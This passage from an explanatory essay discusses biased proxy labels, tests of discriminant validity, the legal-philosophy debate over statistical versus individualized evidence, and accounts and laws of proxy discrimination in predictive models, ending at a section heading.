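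- If the target produces the label, as offending leads to arrest, Y must be independent of A given Y*.
- If the label produces the target, as high blood pressure leads to strokes, Y* must be independent of A given Y.

Suppose the police arrest half of all reoffenders in one district and a quarter in another, and never arrest an innocent person. The first condition fails because reoffenders' chances of arrest differ between the districts. Suppose also that a model correctly gives some people in each district a 20% chance of arrest. Of these people, 40% will reoffend in the first district and 80% in the second. The model therefore treats the districts alike when judged by arrests but very differently when judged by reoffending. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that trying to make a model fairer according to a biased label, for instance by training a separate model for each group, can make it less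 fair according to the target.

An unbiased label of the first kind is more useful. If people with the same score have different rates of the label in different groups, their rates of the target must also differ. Equal rates of the label don't guarantee equal rates of the target, though, because a noisy label can hide the difference. A second, unbiased label can therefore reveal a fault that the original label hides, as the count of chronic illnesses did when the original label was health spending. But both conditions depend on the target, so developers need outside knowledge to decide which labels are unbiased.

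*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* offers a test that uses only observed data. The developer chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable stand-ins for the target, and an impermissible one that the model should not be predicting. The test with several permissible outcomes then has four steps:

1. Convert the model's scores into probabilities for each outcome separately, using data kept aside for this purpose.
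2. Measure how badly these probabilities predict each outcome for each person.
3. Rank the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted.
4. Compare the impermissible outcome's average rank with the ranks that result from shuffling the outcomes at random.

The model passes if it predicts the impermissible outcome significantly worse than the permissible ones. A failure is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

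In the first application, a model used test scores and college grades to predict which law students would earn above-median grades in their first year. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender, which was predicted worse than all three permissible outcomes for 45.7% of students, but failed it for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. A second model, trained to hide race from an adversary that tried to detect it, also failed.

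The second application was COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years. COMPAS failed the test for two defendant characteristics, being under 25 and being Black, although the result for race missed the threshold narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 when it needed 0.025.

These results need care, because the comparison favours lopsided outcomes. In the law school data, 93% of students were white. If a model gave every student the same score, the first step would convert that score into a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median grades. The usual measure of error, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, would be 0.07 for each white student's race and 0.69 for any student's grades. The model would therefore seem to predict race better than first-year grades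 for 93% of students, even though its scores contain no information about either. Similarly, a useless model could pass the test if the permissible outcome were lopsided and the impermissible one evenly split.

Other evidence supports the concern about race in the ordinary law school model. The model gave a random white student a higher score than a random non-white student 89% of the time. It gave a random student with above-median first-year grades a higher score than one with below-median grades 63% of the time. These figures do not depend on how common each outcome is. The second model's failure is harder to interpret because its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than with any of the permissible outcomes.

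Even if a score clearly passed this test, its convergent validity would remain untested. The score might predict re-arrest much better than it predicts race, but re-arrest could still be a poor measure of offending.

On the measurement view, each account in the flood case is a reading of whether the bridge had already fallen, and a witness's past record is evidence that their reports depend on what happened rather than on rumour. If townspeople repeat one version, the model may give them weight only to the extent that they and the witness would have gone wrong for different reasons.

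## The view that evidence must respond to the particular case

Courts rely on witnesses who are sometimes wrong, but they usually refuse to rely on a bare statistic that makes the same conclusion just as probable. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. Many of them think the courts have noticed a real difference, because what a witness says depends on what happened in the case at hand, while a statistic about similar cases does not.

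### The bus and the gatecrashers

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes two versions of a bus accident. In one, an eyewitness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, there is no eyewitness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. A finding against the company has a 30% chance of being wrong in both versions, yet a court would normally find against the company only in the first. This is odd, because civil courts are supposed to require only that a claim be more likely true than false.

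In the gatecrasher case, a thousand people attend an event, but only ten bought tickets. Any given spectator, such as John, has a 99% chance of being a gatecrasher. Convicting John on this basis seems wrong, and the same reasoning would convict all thousand spectators, including the ten who paid.

In Bayes' theorem, Blue Bus's market share only sets the prior odds, at 7 to 3. It has a likelihood ratio of 1 because it is the same whoever owned the bus in the accident. The witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, which takes even prior odds to 7 to 3. The final probability is 70% in both cases, so any difference between the two kinds of evidence must lie in something other than this probability.

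We can also compare statistical evidence with testimony in the flood example. Suppose surveyors' records show that eight in ten of the timber bridges lost in that valley had collapsed before any water reached them. These records make it 80% likely that the bridge had already fallen. If the prior odds are even, it is equally likely when a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that the bridge had already fallen.

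### A causal connection

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, imagines that a weaving taxi forces a driver off the road at night. The driver cannot see its colour, but Red Cab operates six in ten of the town's cabs. Thomson suggests that this evidence lacks an appropriate causal connection with the fact in dispute. Other evidence could have one. If a passer-by thought the cab looked red, its being red would explain the impression. If Red Cab had given its drivers a party that became a drunken brawl, the party would explain the accident. If a red cab with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, the drunkenness would explain both crashes.

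Thomson counts some statistics as individualized evidence, such as figures showing that a company's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population. These figures qualify because an intention to discriminate would explain both the disparity and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

Thomson thinks the causal connection matters because a jury should not be right by luck. Suppose two people independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other 5, and a single pellet kills. A jury that convicts the first of murder on these numbers has good reason to think the verdict true, but if it is true, the jury was lucky. Evidence that the crime itself produced would guarantee the verdict. A criminal jury must be sure beyond a reasonable doubt, though not certain, that it has such a guarantee, and a civil jury need only think it more likely than not.

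Thomson accepts that a witness's error rate affects how confident we can be that the cab's colour caused the report. In the flood case, a witness's past accuracy likewise helps a reader judge whether the state of the bridge caused the account.

Fine detail counts as evidence of a disputed fact only if that fact would explain it. The driver's impression of a cab is evidence that it was a cab but not that it was red, because being red would not explain why it looked like a cab. A vivid description of the roar of the water suggests at most that the witness was there. A remark that the fallen planks were still dry is better evidence of an earlier collapse, which would explain why they were dry.

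As Smith points out in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, a false report has no such causal link, but a court may reasonably accept it if nothing casts doubt on the witness. Thomson can answer that the court needs only good reason to believe the link exists. The standard then concerns the court's confidence in a causal account that may be false.

### Sensitivity

Enoch and colleagues start from a puzzle about lotteries. After a draw, someone who holds one of a million tickets and has not heard the result can be almost certain that the ticket lost, but does not know it. Someone else holds one of a thousand tickets and reads in the newspaper that another number won. This second person does seem to know that their ticket lost, even if the chance of a misprint leaves it with the same one-in-a-million chance of having won.

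Enoch and colleagues explain the difference by sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the believer would most probably not have held it had it been false. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have looked the same if the first had won. Likewise, if another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably have named that company, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses. They claim only that a sensitive belief is better than an insensitive one, other things being equal, not that all knowledge is sensitive.

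A belief about the bridge is sensitive if it rests on a good witness's account, but not if it rests on the valley's records. The witness's past accuracy is harder to classify. If the bridge had been standing, a reader who trusts this witness would probably have read that it was. But if the reader also concludes from the witness's record that the witness made no mistake this time, that belief is insensitive, because the record would be the same if the witness had made one. Sensitivity also does not rule out double counting. A copied account would have changed along with the original, so a belief based on the copy is sensitive, even though the copy adds no evidence to the original.

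Smith offers two counterexamples. In the first, a witness really did see a Blue Bus bus, but would have blamed the company anyway because of a private grudge. The testimony is insensitive, yet a court that knows nothing of the grudge may accept it. In the second, people carry 100 televisions out of a shop during a riot, only one of them paid for, and Joe is caught with one. If Joe stole it on impulse, he would otherwise have gone home empty-handed, and there would be no evidence against him. The statistic is then sensitive to his guilt, but convicting him on it still seems wrong. If Joe is the one customer who paid, the same statistic is insensitive, so the court would have to know whether he is guilty to know whether its evidence is sensitive.

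Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, defend the account against counterexamples and against the legal scholar Michael Pardo. Pardo prefers a requirement of safety, which is roughly that a belief could not easily have been false. But Smith's point about Joe is especially damaging where nobody ever observes the target, because a reader cannot tell from a description of the flood whether its author would have told the same story anyway.

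### Normic support

One can apply Smith's alternative by looking only at the evidence. Evidence normically supports a conclusion if, given that evidence, more explanation would be needed if the conclusion were false than if it were true. If the eyewitness is wrong about the bus, something must account for the error, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. If Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses and another company's bus caused the accident, nothing special needs explaining, just as nothing does when a particular lottery ticket wins, since some ticket has to win.

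Smith proposes normic support as a requirement for a verdict that can be added to high probability. Neither ensures the other. Suppose ten independent factors each had a 7% chance of misleading a witness. Any error would have an explanation, as normic support requires, but the chance that none of them misled the witness is only 0.93¹⁰, or 48%.

A single account of the flood would normically support what it reports, but Smith thinks that a second witness who contradicts the first arguably removes this support. The two accounts of the bridge contradict each other, so one witness must be wrong, and the error needs explaining either way. One witness has a record of 90% accuracy and the other 80%, which makes an error by the first rarer but not clearly more in need of explanation. An accurate detail that only someone watching the collapse could have known would give an account more support, because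 the detail's accuracy would be unexplained if the account were mistaken. Without such a detail, a reader who follows the normic standard may have to suspend judgment, even though the more reliable witness is 69% likely to be right.

Extending the standard from verdicts to ordinary beliefs creates a problem. Someone who believes they won't be able to afford a safari next year is committed to believing that they won't win a large lottery prize. If the odds can't justify the second belief, the first seems unjustified too. Smith thinks the theory can solve this problem.

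### Knowing a probability

The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that legal proof requires knowledge, but that a person can know a probability. A civil court must know that the defendant is probably liable, while a criminal court must know that the defendant is guilty. To know either, the court must rule out the relevant alternatives. Moss adds a moral "rule of consideration", which says that when we form opinions about people, we must often keep in mind that they may be exceptions to the statistics. A jury cannot use the stadium figures to rule out that John is an exception, so it cannot know from them that he is even probably guilty.

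This account handles lotteries well. Nobody owes consideration to a ticket, so the holder can know that it has probably lost without knowing that it has lost. Nobody owes consideration to a bridge either, so a reader could know from the valley's records that it had probably fallen. The rule might apply to dismissing a witness because of a poor record, since that is a judgment about a person. *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* (Smartt 2020) argues for rejecting Moss's account of legal proof because it depends crucially on this rule.

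A statistic can be accurate and still mislead. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, which is whether one can legitimately extend it to unobserved cases. People who believe a statistic also have an implicit picture of the circumstances in which it would hold, and that picture can be wrong even when the figure is right. For example, a witness may have been right 90% of the time, but about market prices in daylight. Applying that figure to a bridge seen at night would be a mistake that rechecking the 90% would not reveal. Testimony therefore shares some of the problems of statistics, and Enoch and colleagues accept that choosing the right comparison class is difficult for an eyewitness's reliability as well as for market shares.

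### Entitlement

Philosophers use "entitlement" more narrowly than in ordinary speech, for a warrant that does not depend on having an argument. Tyler Burge argued in 1993 that people are entitled to accept what others tell them, if they understand it and have no stronger reason for doubt. They need not first show that the speaker is reliable, just as they need no theory of vision to trust their eyes. This would help explain why a court can start by believing a witness but has no similar presumption in favor of market-share evidence. Elizabeth Fricker objected in 1994 that such a presumption makes hearers gullible, and that they should watch speakers for signs of dishonesty or incompetence.

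Crispin Wright's 2004 notion of entitlement concerns what an inquiry has to take for granted. A historian, for example, assumes that the world did not come into existence five minutes ago complete with old documents. Wright held that one may trust such a presupposition without evidence if there is no sufficient reason to doubt it and if any attempt to justify it would need further presuppositions that are no more secure. Critics question whether this gives any reason to think the presupposition is true, rather than a reason to continue the inquiry.

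Neither kind of entitlement settles which witness to believe. Burge's presumption supports both accounts equally, and their contradiction gives a reason to doubt each. Wright's entitlement allows a historian to trust that documents can record the past at all, but it does not cover an assumption such as "confident witnesses are usually right", which the historian can test on other events.

### DNA matches

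DNA evidence is the hardest test for these theories because it looks statistical and courts accept it. Suppose police search a database for DNA found at a crime scene and get a "cold hit", a match with someone whom nothing else connects to the crime. Smith holds that a conviction on this evidence alone would fail the normic standard, because two people can share a profile by chance and the coincidence would need no explanation. American courts have convicted people on little more than a cold hit. Smith leaves open whether those convictions were wrong or count against the theory.

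Enoch and colleagues reach the opposite verdict. If the suspect had not committed the crime, the police very likely would not have found the suspect's DNA there, so the evidence is sensitive. But the difficulty about Joe applies here too, because that claim is true only if the suspect really left the sample.

Thomson considered a witness who sees a killer with four features that only one man in ten million shares. In a world of a billion men, a hundred would fit, so the chance that a particular one of them is the killer is 1%. If the witness also sees a fifth feature, so rare that only the defendant is likely to have all five, Thomson counts the description as individualized evidence against the defendant. Thomson did not discuss DNA, but by the same reasoning a DNA match could pass the causal test if the profile were rare enough. Whether evidence is about the individual would then depend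 partly on a frequency, which the test seemed to avoid.

### Following the probabilities

Opponents reply that belief should follow the probability, whatever kind of evidence it comes from, as the rule of total evidence requires. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) argue that the laws of probability help courts avoid contradictions, and they apply these laws to the blue-bus case, but they do not claim that good fact-finding must be Bayesian.

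Leaving out the statistic can lead a court to the less likely conclusion. Suppose Blue Bus owns 90% of the buses, a rival with red buses owns the rest, and a witness who is right 70% of the time says that the bus was red. The odds that it was blue are 9/1 × 3/7, or 27 to 7, a probability of 79%. A court that ignored the market share and started from even odds would be 70% confident that it was red.

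Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence can be enough for a conviction or a finding of liability. Even if such evidence cannot give a jury knowledge, a verdict may not need knowledge. Enoch and colleagues, despite their own theory of sensitivity, agree that it does not. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that is less strict about sensitivity but convicts fewer innocent people. They call a preference for the first "knowledge fetishism", and they return to this charge in *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* (2021).

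Their own defence of the courts is based on incentives and adapts an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico about evidence of a defendant's character. Suppose John is deciding whether to buy a ticket and knows that courts will rely on the proportion of gatecrashers. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashing, he will be convicted even if he pays. If hardly anyone is, he will escape conviction even if he climbs the fence. The law therefore gives him almost no reason to pay. It would give him one only if he could truly think, "If I don't gatecrash, they won't punish me." After the event, this becomes the claim that the court would not have punished him if he had not gatecrashed, which has the same form as sensitivity.

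The argument is weaker when the rule doesn't affect anyone's conduct. Would-be criminals rarely know whether police will find matching DNA, so accepting DNA evidence does little harm to their incentives. No rule can influence conduct in the case of a flood long ago, so the legal reason for discounting the valley's records doesn't apply.

Refusing statistical evidence can also be unjust to the person who suffered the harm. Ross (2021) argues this in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, using lawsuits over drugs and industrial negligence in which the victim can identify a group of possible culprits but not the one responsible. In 1980, for instance, the Supreme Court of California allowed people harmed by a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy to claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share.

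### Believing, asserting and acting

Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the evidence is supposed to justify. Smith accepts that one may believe Joe very probably stole the television, but objects to concluding that he did. Enoch and colleagues report a similar suggestion from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, that statistics can support degrees of belief but not outright belief. Given the two witnesses' records, a reader can therefore be 69% confident that the bridge had fallen without believing it outright.

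A speaker who asserts something also takes on a duty to the listener. In one of Thomson's examples, Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery. Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose", and urges him to throw them away. Alfred has a 95% chance of being right, but Bert would reasonably feel misled if he learned that Alfred was relying only on the odds, which Bert already knew. Saying "I know" invites the listener to rely on the claim, so the speaker needs better grounds as the listener's possible loss grows. Alfred could acceptably have said, "You will very probably lose". Someone who tells an enquirer flatly that the bridge had fallen, based on the valley's records, makes the same mistake as Alfred.

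Action can require much less than belief. Enoch and colleagues note that a delicatessen's bad record is reason enough to avoid its sandwiches, whether or not today's are safe. If an unnoticed weakness in a similar bridge would cost ten times as much as an inspection, an engineer should inspect the bridge whenever the probability of a weakness exceeds 10%. Blame may require more than either, and Enoch and colleagues leave open whether it has to rest on sensitive evidence. If it does, a reader could bet on the more reliable witness's account of the bridge without being justified in calling the other witness a liar.

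## The view that some accurate cues are wrong to use

Women tend to drive more safely than men, so a car insurer that knows a driver's sex can predict claims more accurately. A law that forbids insurers to use sex therefore excludes a good cue. Race and sex also help to predict many of the outcomes that employers and banks care about, yet the law restricts their use. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, notes that courts sometimes defend rules of this kind by saying that these traits are irrelevant to whether someone will do a job well or repay a loan. If the traits never helped, a concern for accuracy would be enough to exclude them, so a moral objection to using a cue makes a difference only when the cue is accurate.

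Deleting the trait from the data does not solve the problem, because other cues can carry the same information. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an insurer whose model uses part-time work. Suppose half of all drivers are women, and that 6% of women and 10% of men make a claim each year, whatever hours they work. If 40% of women and 10% of men work part-time, four in five part-time workers are women. The claim rate for part-time workers is then 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 10% = 6.8%, against 8.4% for full-time workers. A model without data on sex will still learn to charge part-time workers less, although their hours have no effect on their driving.

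Writers on discrimination call such a cue a "proxy" for the protected trait. Here it is called a "stand-in", to distinguish it from a proxy label, which replaces the target. Hellman writes S for the protected trait, P for the possible stand-in and T for the target. A decision based on S is disparate treatment, which American law rarely permits. A decision based on a neutral feature needs a defence only if it disproportionately disadvantages people with S (disparate impact), and that defence is much easier to make than one for disparate treatment. If P is a stand-in for S, decisions based on P should have to meet the strict standard that applies to S.

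### When a cue stands in for a trait

A feature is not a proxy for a trait just because it correlates with it. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, considers a genetic test for the allele that causes sickle cell anaemia. The result correlates with race, but it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses it to predict the disease is using a stand-in for race. Defining proxies by correlation alone would also make almost any interesting feature a proxy for race, since almost all of them correlate with it at least weakly.

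Hellman tests three narrower accounts on two cases. In "Facebook Group", which comes from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, the law forbids life insurers to use genetic information. An insurer's model instead uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. In "Unintentional Redlining", a bank's model has no data on race but uses postcodes to predict who will repay a loan, and it turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants. Redlining is the old practice of refusing services to whole neighbourhoods because of their racial or ethnic make-up.

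Prince and Schwarcz propose a statistical test. As Hellman reads it, a cue P is a stand-in for a trait S if P predicts the target T only because it correlates with S, so P stops being useful once one controls for S. By this test, part-time work is a stand-in for sex, because part-time and full-time workers of the same sex make the same number of claims. Membership of the Facebook group is a stand-in for the genetic disease. But postcodes also reflect wealth and income, so they still predict repayment among people of the same race. The test therefore does not count postcodes as a stand-in for race, although Hellman thinks they can plausibly be described as one.

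This counterexample depends on the word "only". Tschantz quotes a passage from Prince and Schwarcz that requires the cue's usefulness to derive "at least in part" from its disparate impact. On that reading, the test would cover postcodes if controlling for race made them even slightly less predictive. It would probably also cover income and many other cues that lenders routinely use.

Other accounts define a stand-in by its link to past injustice. Hellman earlier proposed, then criticised, the idea that a feature is a stand-in for a protected trait if the two correlate because of a history of discrimination or injustice. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson holds that a feature is a stand-in if it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the protected group, whether or not it correlates with the trait today. Both accounts plausibly cover postcodes,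 since discrimination helped to determine who lives where. They probably do not cover the Facebook group, because people with a genetic disease would seek each other's support even in a society that had never mistreated them.

Under American constitutional law, discrimination depends on intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans, 97.7% of whom were men, preference for civil service jobs. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had chosen the preference "because of" its effect on women and not merely "in spite of" it. Nobody chose the Facebook group or the postcodes to exclude anyone, so neither is a stand-in by this test.

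| Account of a stand-in | Facebook group | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts only through the protected trait | Yes | No |
| It results from past injustice | Probably not | Yes |
| Someone chose it in order to select by the trait | No | No |

Hellman concludes that we cannot tell from the cases which account is descriptively correct, because people use the word "proxy" in all three ways. People really want to know whether the law, or morality, should treat P as if it were S. The answer depends on two further questions.

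Theories of discrimination disagree about whether a decision is discriminatory because of what caused it or because of the reasons the decision-maker acted on. Suppose an employer sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously thinks less of an applicant's experience because the applicant is Black. This is discrimination on the first theory but not on the second. A machine-learning model has no reasons in this sense, so on the second theory it uses proxies only if a person tells it to.

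The other question is why the trait is protected. Hellman favours the causal theory of discrimination and thinks race and sex are protected because treating people differently on these grounds is especially likely to demean them. Using a stand-in must therefore express something similar. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same as rejecting women, so Wellesley is a stand-in for sex. A university that favours applicants whose parents have no degree, in order to admit more Black and Latino students, is not using a stand-in for race, because this preference does not carry the same message. Postcodes fall in between, since people still associate them with redlining.

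In another passage that Tschantz quotes, Prince and Schwarcz argue for a different theory of protection, in which laws against using directly predictive traits aim to prevent particular outcomes for the protected group. If so, an insurer should not use membership in the Facebook group, whatever that membership expresses, because using it leads to the same refusals as using a genetic test.

### Paths from the trait to the prediction

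Computer scientists have tried to make these ideas precise enough to test. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph. Their first example is a study of admissions at Berkeley, which accepted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments they did slightly better than men. The graph has two paths:

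sex → department → decision

sex → decision

A resolving variable is one that the protected trait influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view on which every path from the trait to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. In university admissions, if choice of department is resolving, only the direct path from gender to admission is a problem. We can't determine from the graph whether to accept choice of department as resolving, and someone who thought the university had steered women away from certain departments might not accept it.

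On the opposite, "benevolent" view, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy variable, which is an effect of the trait that we decide should not influence the prediction. Let R be the prediction. R is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Here "do" means setting P to a value and letting its effects follow. The condition resembles counterfactual invariance, but it compares distributions of predictions rather than individual cases.

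Suppose S is sex, P is 1 for graduates of a women's college and 0 for everyone else, and X is an applicant's number of contacts in an industry. Attending such a college reduces the number of contacts by 4, and N stands for other causes:

X = αS − 4P + N

A model that scores applicants by X alone penalises these graduates by four contacts, even though it has no data on P. The score X + 4P removes the penalty because it equals αS + N, so the developer has to give the model the stand-in, P, to cancel its influence. The score can still depend on sex through αS, which the benevolent view allows. To remove this influence of sex while keeping any that are accepted, the model would generally need sex itself as an input, which the law may forbid.

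These definitions require the right causal graph, which data alone may not reveal. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical worlds. In one, S affects an accepted qualification, the qualification produces the outcome, and the best prediction depends on the qualification alone. In the other, S affects the outcome directly, the outcome affects a second feature, and the best prediction adds S to that feature. Every observable frequency is the same in both worlds, but only the second contains unresolved discrimination. They argue that similar coincidences arise naturally when people design predictors, though this one may seem contrived.

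### Stand-ins inside a program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, examine the model's own program and need no causal graph. Suppose a city has four postcodes of equal size, two with only white residents and two with only Black residents, and half of each group is keen to borrow. A bank could use any of these programs:

| Program | Who gets an offer | White residents | Black residents |
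|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Everyone in the two white postcodes | 100% | 0% |
| Mixed | Everyone in one white and one Black postcode | 50% | 50% |
| Masked | Keen residents of white postcodes, and other residents of Black postcodes | 50% | 50% |

The masked program makes the same number of offers to both groups, but its offers to Black residents go to those least likely to accept. Comparing offer rates would not distinguish it from the harmless mixed program.

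Datta and colleagues say that a program uses a stand-in if one of its intermediate steps meets two conditions. The result of the step must match the protected trait perfectly, so that each can be worked out from the other, and changing the result must be able to change the output. The masked program meets both conditions because one of its steps tests whether a postcode is one of the two Black ones. The mixed program tests only whether a postcode is in the chosen pair, and the result is unrelated to race. The match must hold in both directions because a full postcode reveals race in all three programs, so a one-way definition would count the mixed program as using a stand-in too.

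Real stand-ins are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues also measure how fully each condition is met. The match runs from 0 to 1. A step's influence is the probability that the output would change if the step returned another random person's result. In the masked program, the match is 1 and the influence is 1/2, because a random person belongs to the other group half the time.

Datta and colleagues had to look inside the program because no definition based only on inputs and outputs can satisfy four natural requirements. A model that is influenced by the trait itself should count as using it. Replacing an input with a calculation that perfectly reproduces it should make no difference, and neither should adding an input that the model ignores. A model whose inputs are all independent of the trait should not count. These requirements conflict because the influence of a replaced input can cancel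 out in the model as a whole. Since even the program's text does not show which uses are wrong, they leave that decision to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person. They mention that American law does not treat hairstyle as a stand-in for race, however strongly the two correlate.

Lenders often apply a cruder test to each feature before training. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes flagging a feature if, within some range of its values, the protected group's share reaches:

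T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

In this formula, T is a threshold, π is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is a likelihood ratio that the lender chooses. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a ratio of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%, so the test would miss stand-ins for small groups. Setting B to 10 gives thresholds of 91% for the larger group and 24% for the smaller one. Sharma suggests choosing B partly by looking at features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. This makes current practice part of the standard. The test also doesn't account for how a model uses the feature, so it would flag the postcodes in the mixed program.

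Tschantz breaks many such definitions into parts and compares them. The two main parts are capacity, meaning how well P can reproduce the trait, and use, meaning whether P influences the prediction. Some definitions also require the resulting predictions to be correlated with the trait. Prince and Schwarcz require the capacity to be the reason for the use. The definitions also disagree about what capacity is. Kilbertus and colleagues require the trait to be a cause of P. But an employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping trolleys. The answers could serve as a proxy because good health leads to both willingness and low medical costs, even though neither causes the other.

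Tschantz finds no combination of elements that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and concludes that the term covers a cluster of concerns that vary in degree. A precise ban would have to be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. This is a good reason to ask what is wrong with a particular cue before deciding whether to call it a proxy.

### Misleading or merely forbidden

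People who object to a cue may mean that it gives misleading information about the target, or that it is informative but still wrong to use. When nobody observes the target, the data may fit both objections equally well.

Suppose a company trains two models on supervisors' ratings because nobody can observe how well its employees perform. Half the employees are women, and everyone of the same sex performs equally well. Supervisors rate every man 70 and every woman 60. They may be marking women down, or the ratings may be correct and women do worse because the company gives them less training. One model uses sex and predicts 70 for men and 60 for women, while the other ignores sex and predicts 65 for everyone.

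| | Supervisors mark women down | Women get less training |
|---|---|---|
| True performance of men and women | 70 and 70 | 70 and 60 |
| Ratings of men and women | 70 and 60 | 70 and 60 |
| Squared error on performance, using sex | 50 | 0 |
| Squared error on performance, ignoring sex | 25 | 25 |

The ratings look the same whether they are correct or the supervisors are biased. If the supervisors are biased, ignoring sex makes the model more accurate, so no moral argument is needed. If the ratings are correct, doing so makes the model less accurate, and only a moral argument can justify the loss.

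Prince and Schwarcz's test for stand-ins would not distinguish the two situations, because controlling for sex would stop a women's college from predicting ratings in both. Sharma reports that the US Federal Reserve uses a similar definition, and objects that it requires outcome labels. Here the labels themselves are in doubt. Tschantz avoids the difficulty by assuming that everyone agrees it is reasonable to predict reconviction instead of reoffending.

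A better label would solve the problem of biased ratings and leave the permissive view intact, but if women get less training, it would only confirm that sex is informative. Someone who opposes using sex because it is "irrelevant" is relying on a fact that nobody can check, and would have to give way if it proved false. An opponent who thinks its use is demeaning can object in either case. But a company that defends the cue can't show that it is accurate either, because it has tested the cue only against ratings.

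### What the law allows

American employment law has dealt with a version of this problem since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high-school diploma for jobs that had little to do with one, which excluded many Black workers. The Supreme Court allowed a claim of disparate impact, under which an employer must defend such a practice as a business necessity. Tschantz reports that several legal scholars worry almost any trained model would meet this standard, since developers build it from features that correlate with success at the job. The epidemiologist Daniel Westreich and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann would require an employer to show that a model's scores explain performance rather than merely correlate with it. If the label is a supervisor's rating, the scores may not even correlate with performance.

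The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact claims. A 2025 executive order made it policy to eliminate this kind of liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending, amended its rules to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act, unlike some other laws, does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. It adds that fear of liability may lead lenders to consider protected traits when designing policies. Individuals submitted most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the change, and a majority of all comments opposed it.

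The change affects lenders' use of neutral cues such as postcodes. Under the old rules, a borrower could challenge a cue because of its effects. On the CFPB's reading, the Act forbids the cue only if the lender treats people differently because of a protected trait, for instance by choosing postcodes to exclude Black applicants. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a shared characteristic that qualifies people for special credit programmes.

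The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, 2026). The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. It has recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage lender's use of postcodes can still be challenged. Some state laws also allow disparate-impact claims.

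Intention also matters to the Justice Department. Hellman cites a July 2025 memorandum in which Attorney General Pam Bondi told recipients of federal money that neutral criteria are unlawful proxies if adopted to advantage or disadvantage people based on a protected trait. Under that rule, two universities could use the same cue and only one would break the law, because they adopted it for different purposes.

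European Union law can forbid the use of a cue even when nobody intends to discriminate. Weerts and colleagues explain that direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, includes decisions based on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected trait. In the *Dekker* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct discrimination on grounds of sex. The employer generally has no defence, however well pregnancy predicts what it wants to know. Using a cue that is less closely linked to the trait, as postcodes usually are to ethnicity, is more likely to count as indirect discrimination, which a company can justify if the measure is proportionate. Weerts and colleagues propose asking first whether a criterion can stand in for the trait and then whether the model uses it to someone's disadvantage. They warn that the Court has decided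 these cases intuitively and sometimes inconsistently, so passing both tests would not prove a model lawful.

In the flood case, a model that applies the moral view would not discount an account because of the witness's social group, even if members of that group had been wrong more often. It would also ignore a surname or dialect that only reveals the group. It could still take into account how far the witness stood from the bridge, even if members of the group tended to live further away.

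## Whether feedback from a judge who cannot see the target can teach it

A developer who accepts any predictive cue can train a model on historians' verdicts about old disputes and let it find whatever predicts them, but one who holds the causal or the measurement view will first ask how the historians reached those verdicts. Who is right depends on whether a model can learn more from a judge who never sees the target than the judge's opinions.

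### Two models with the same score

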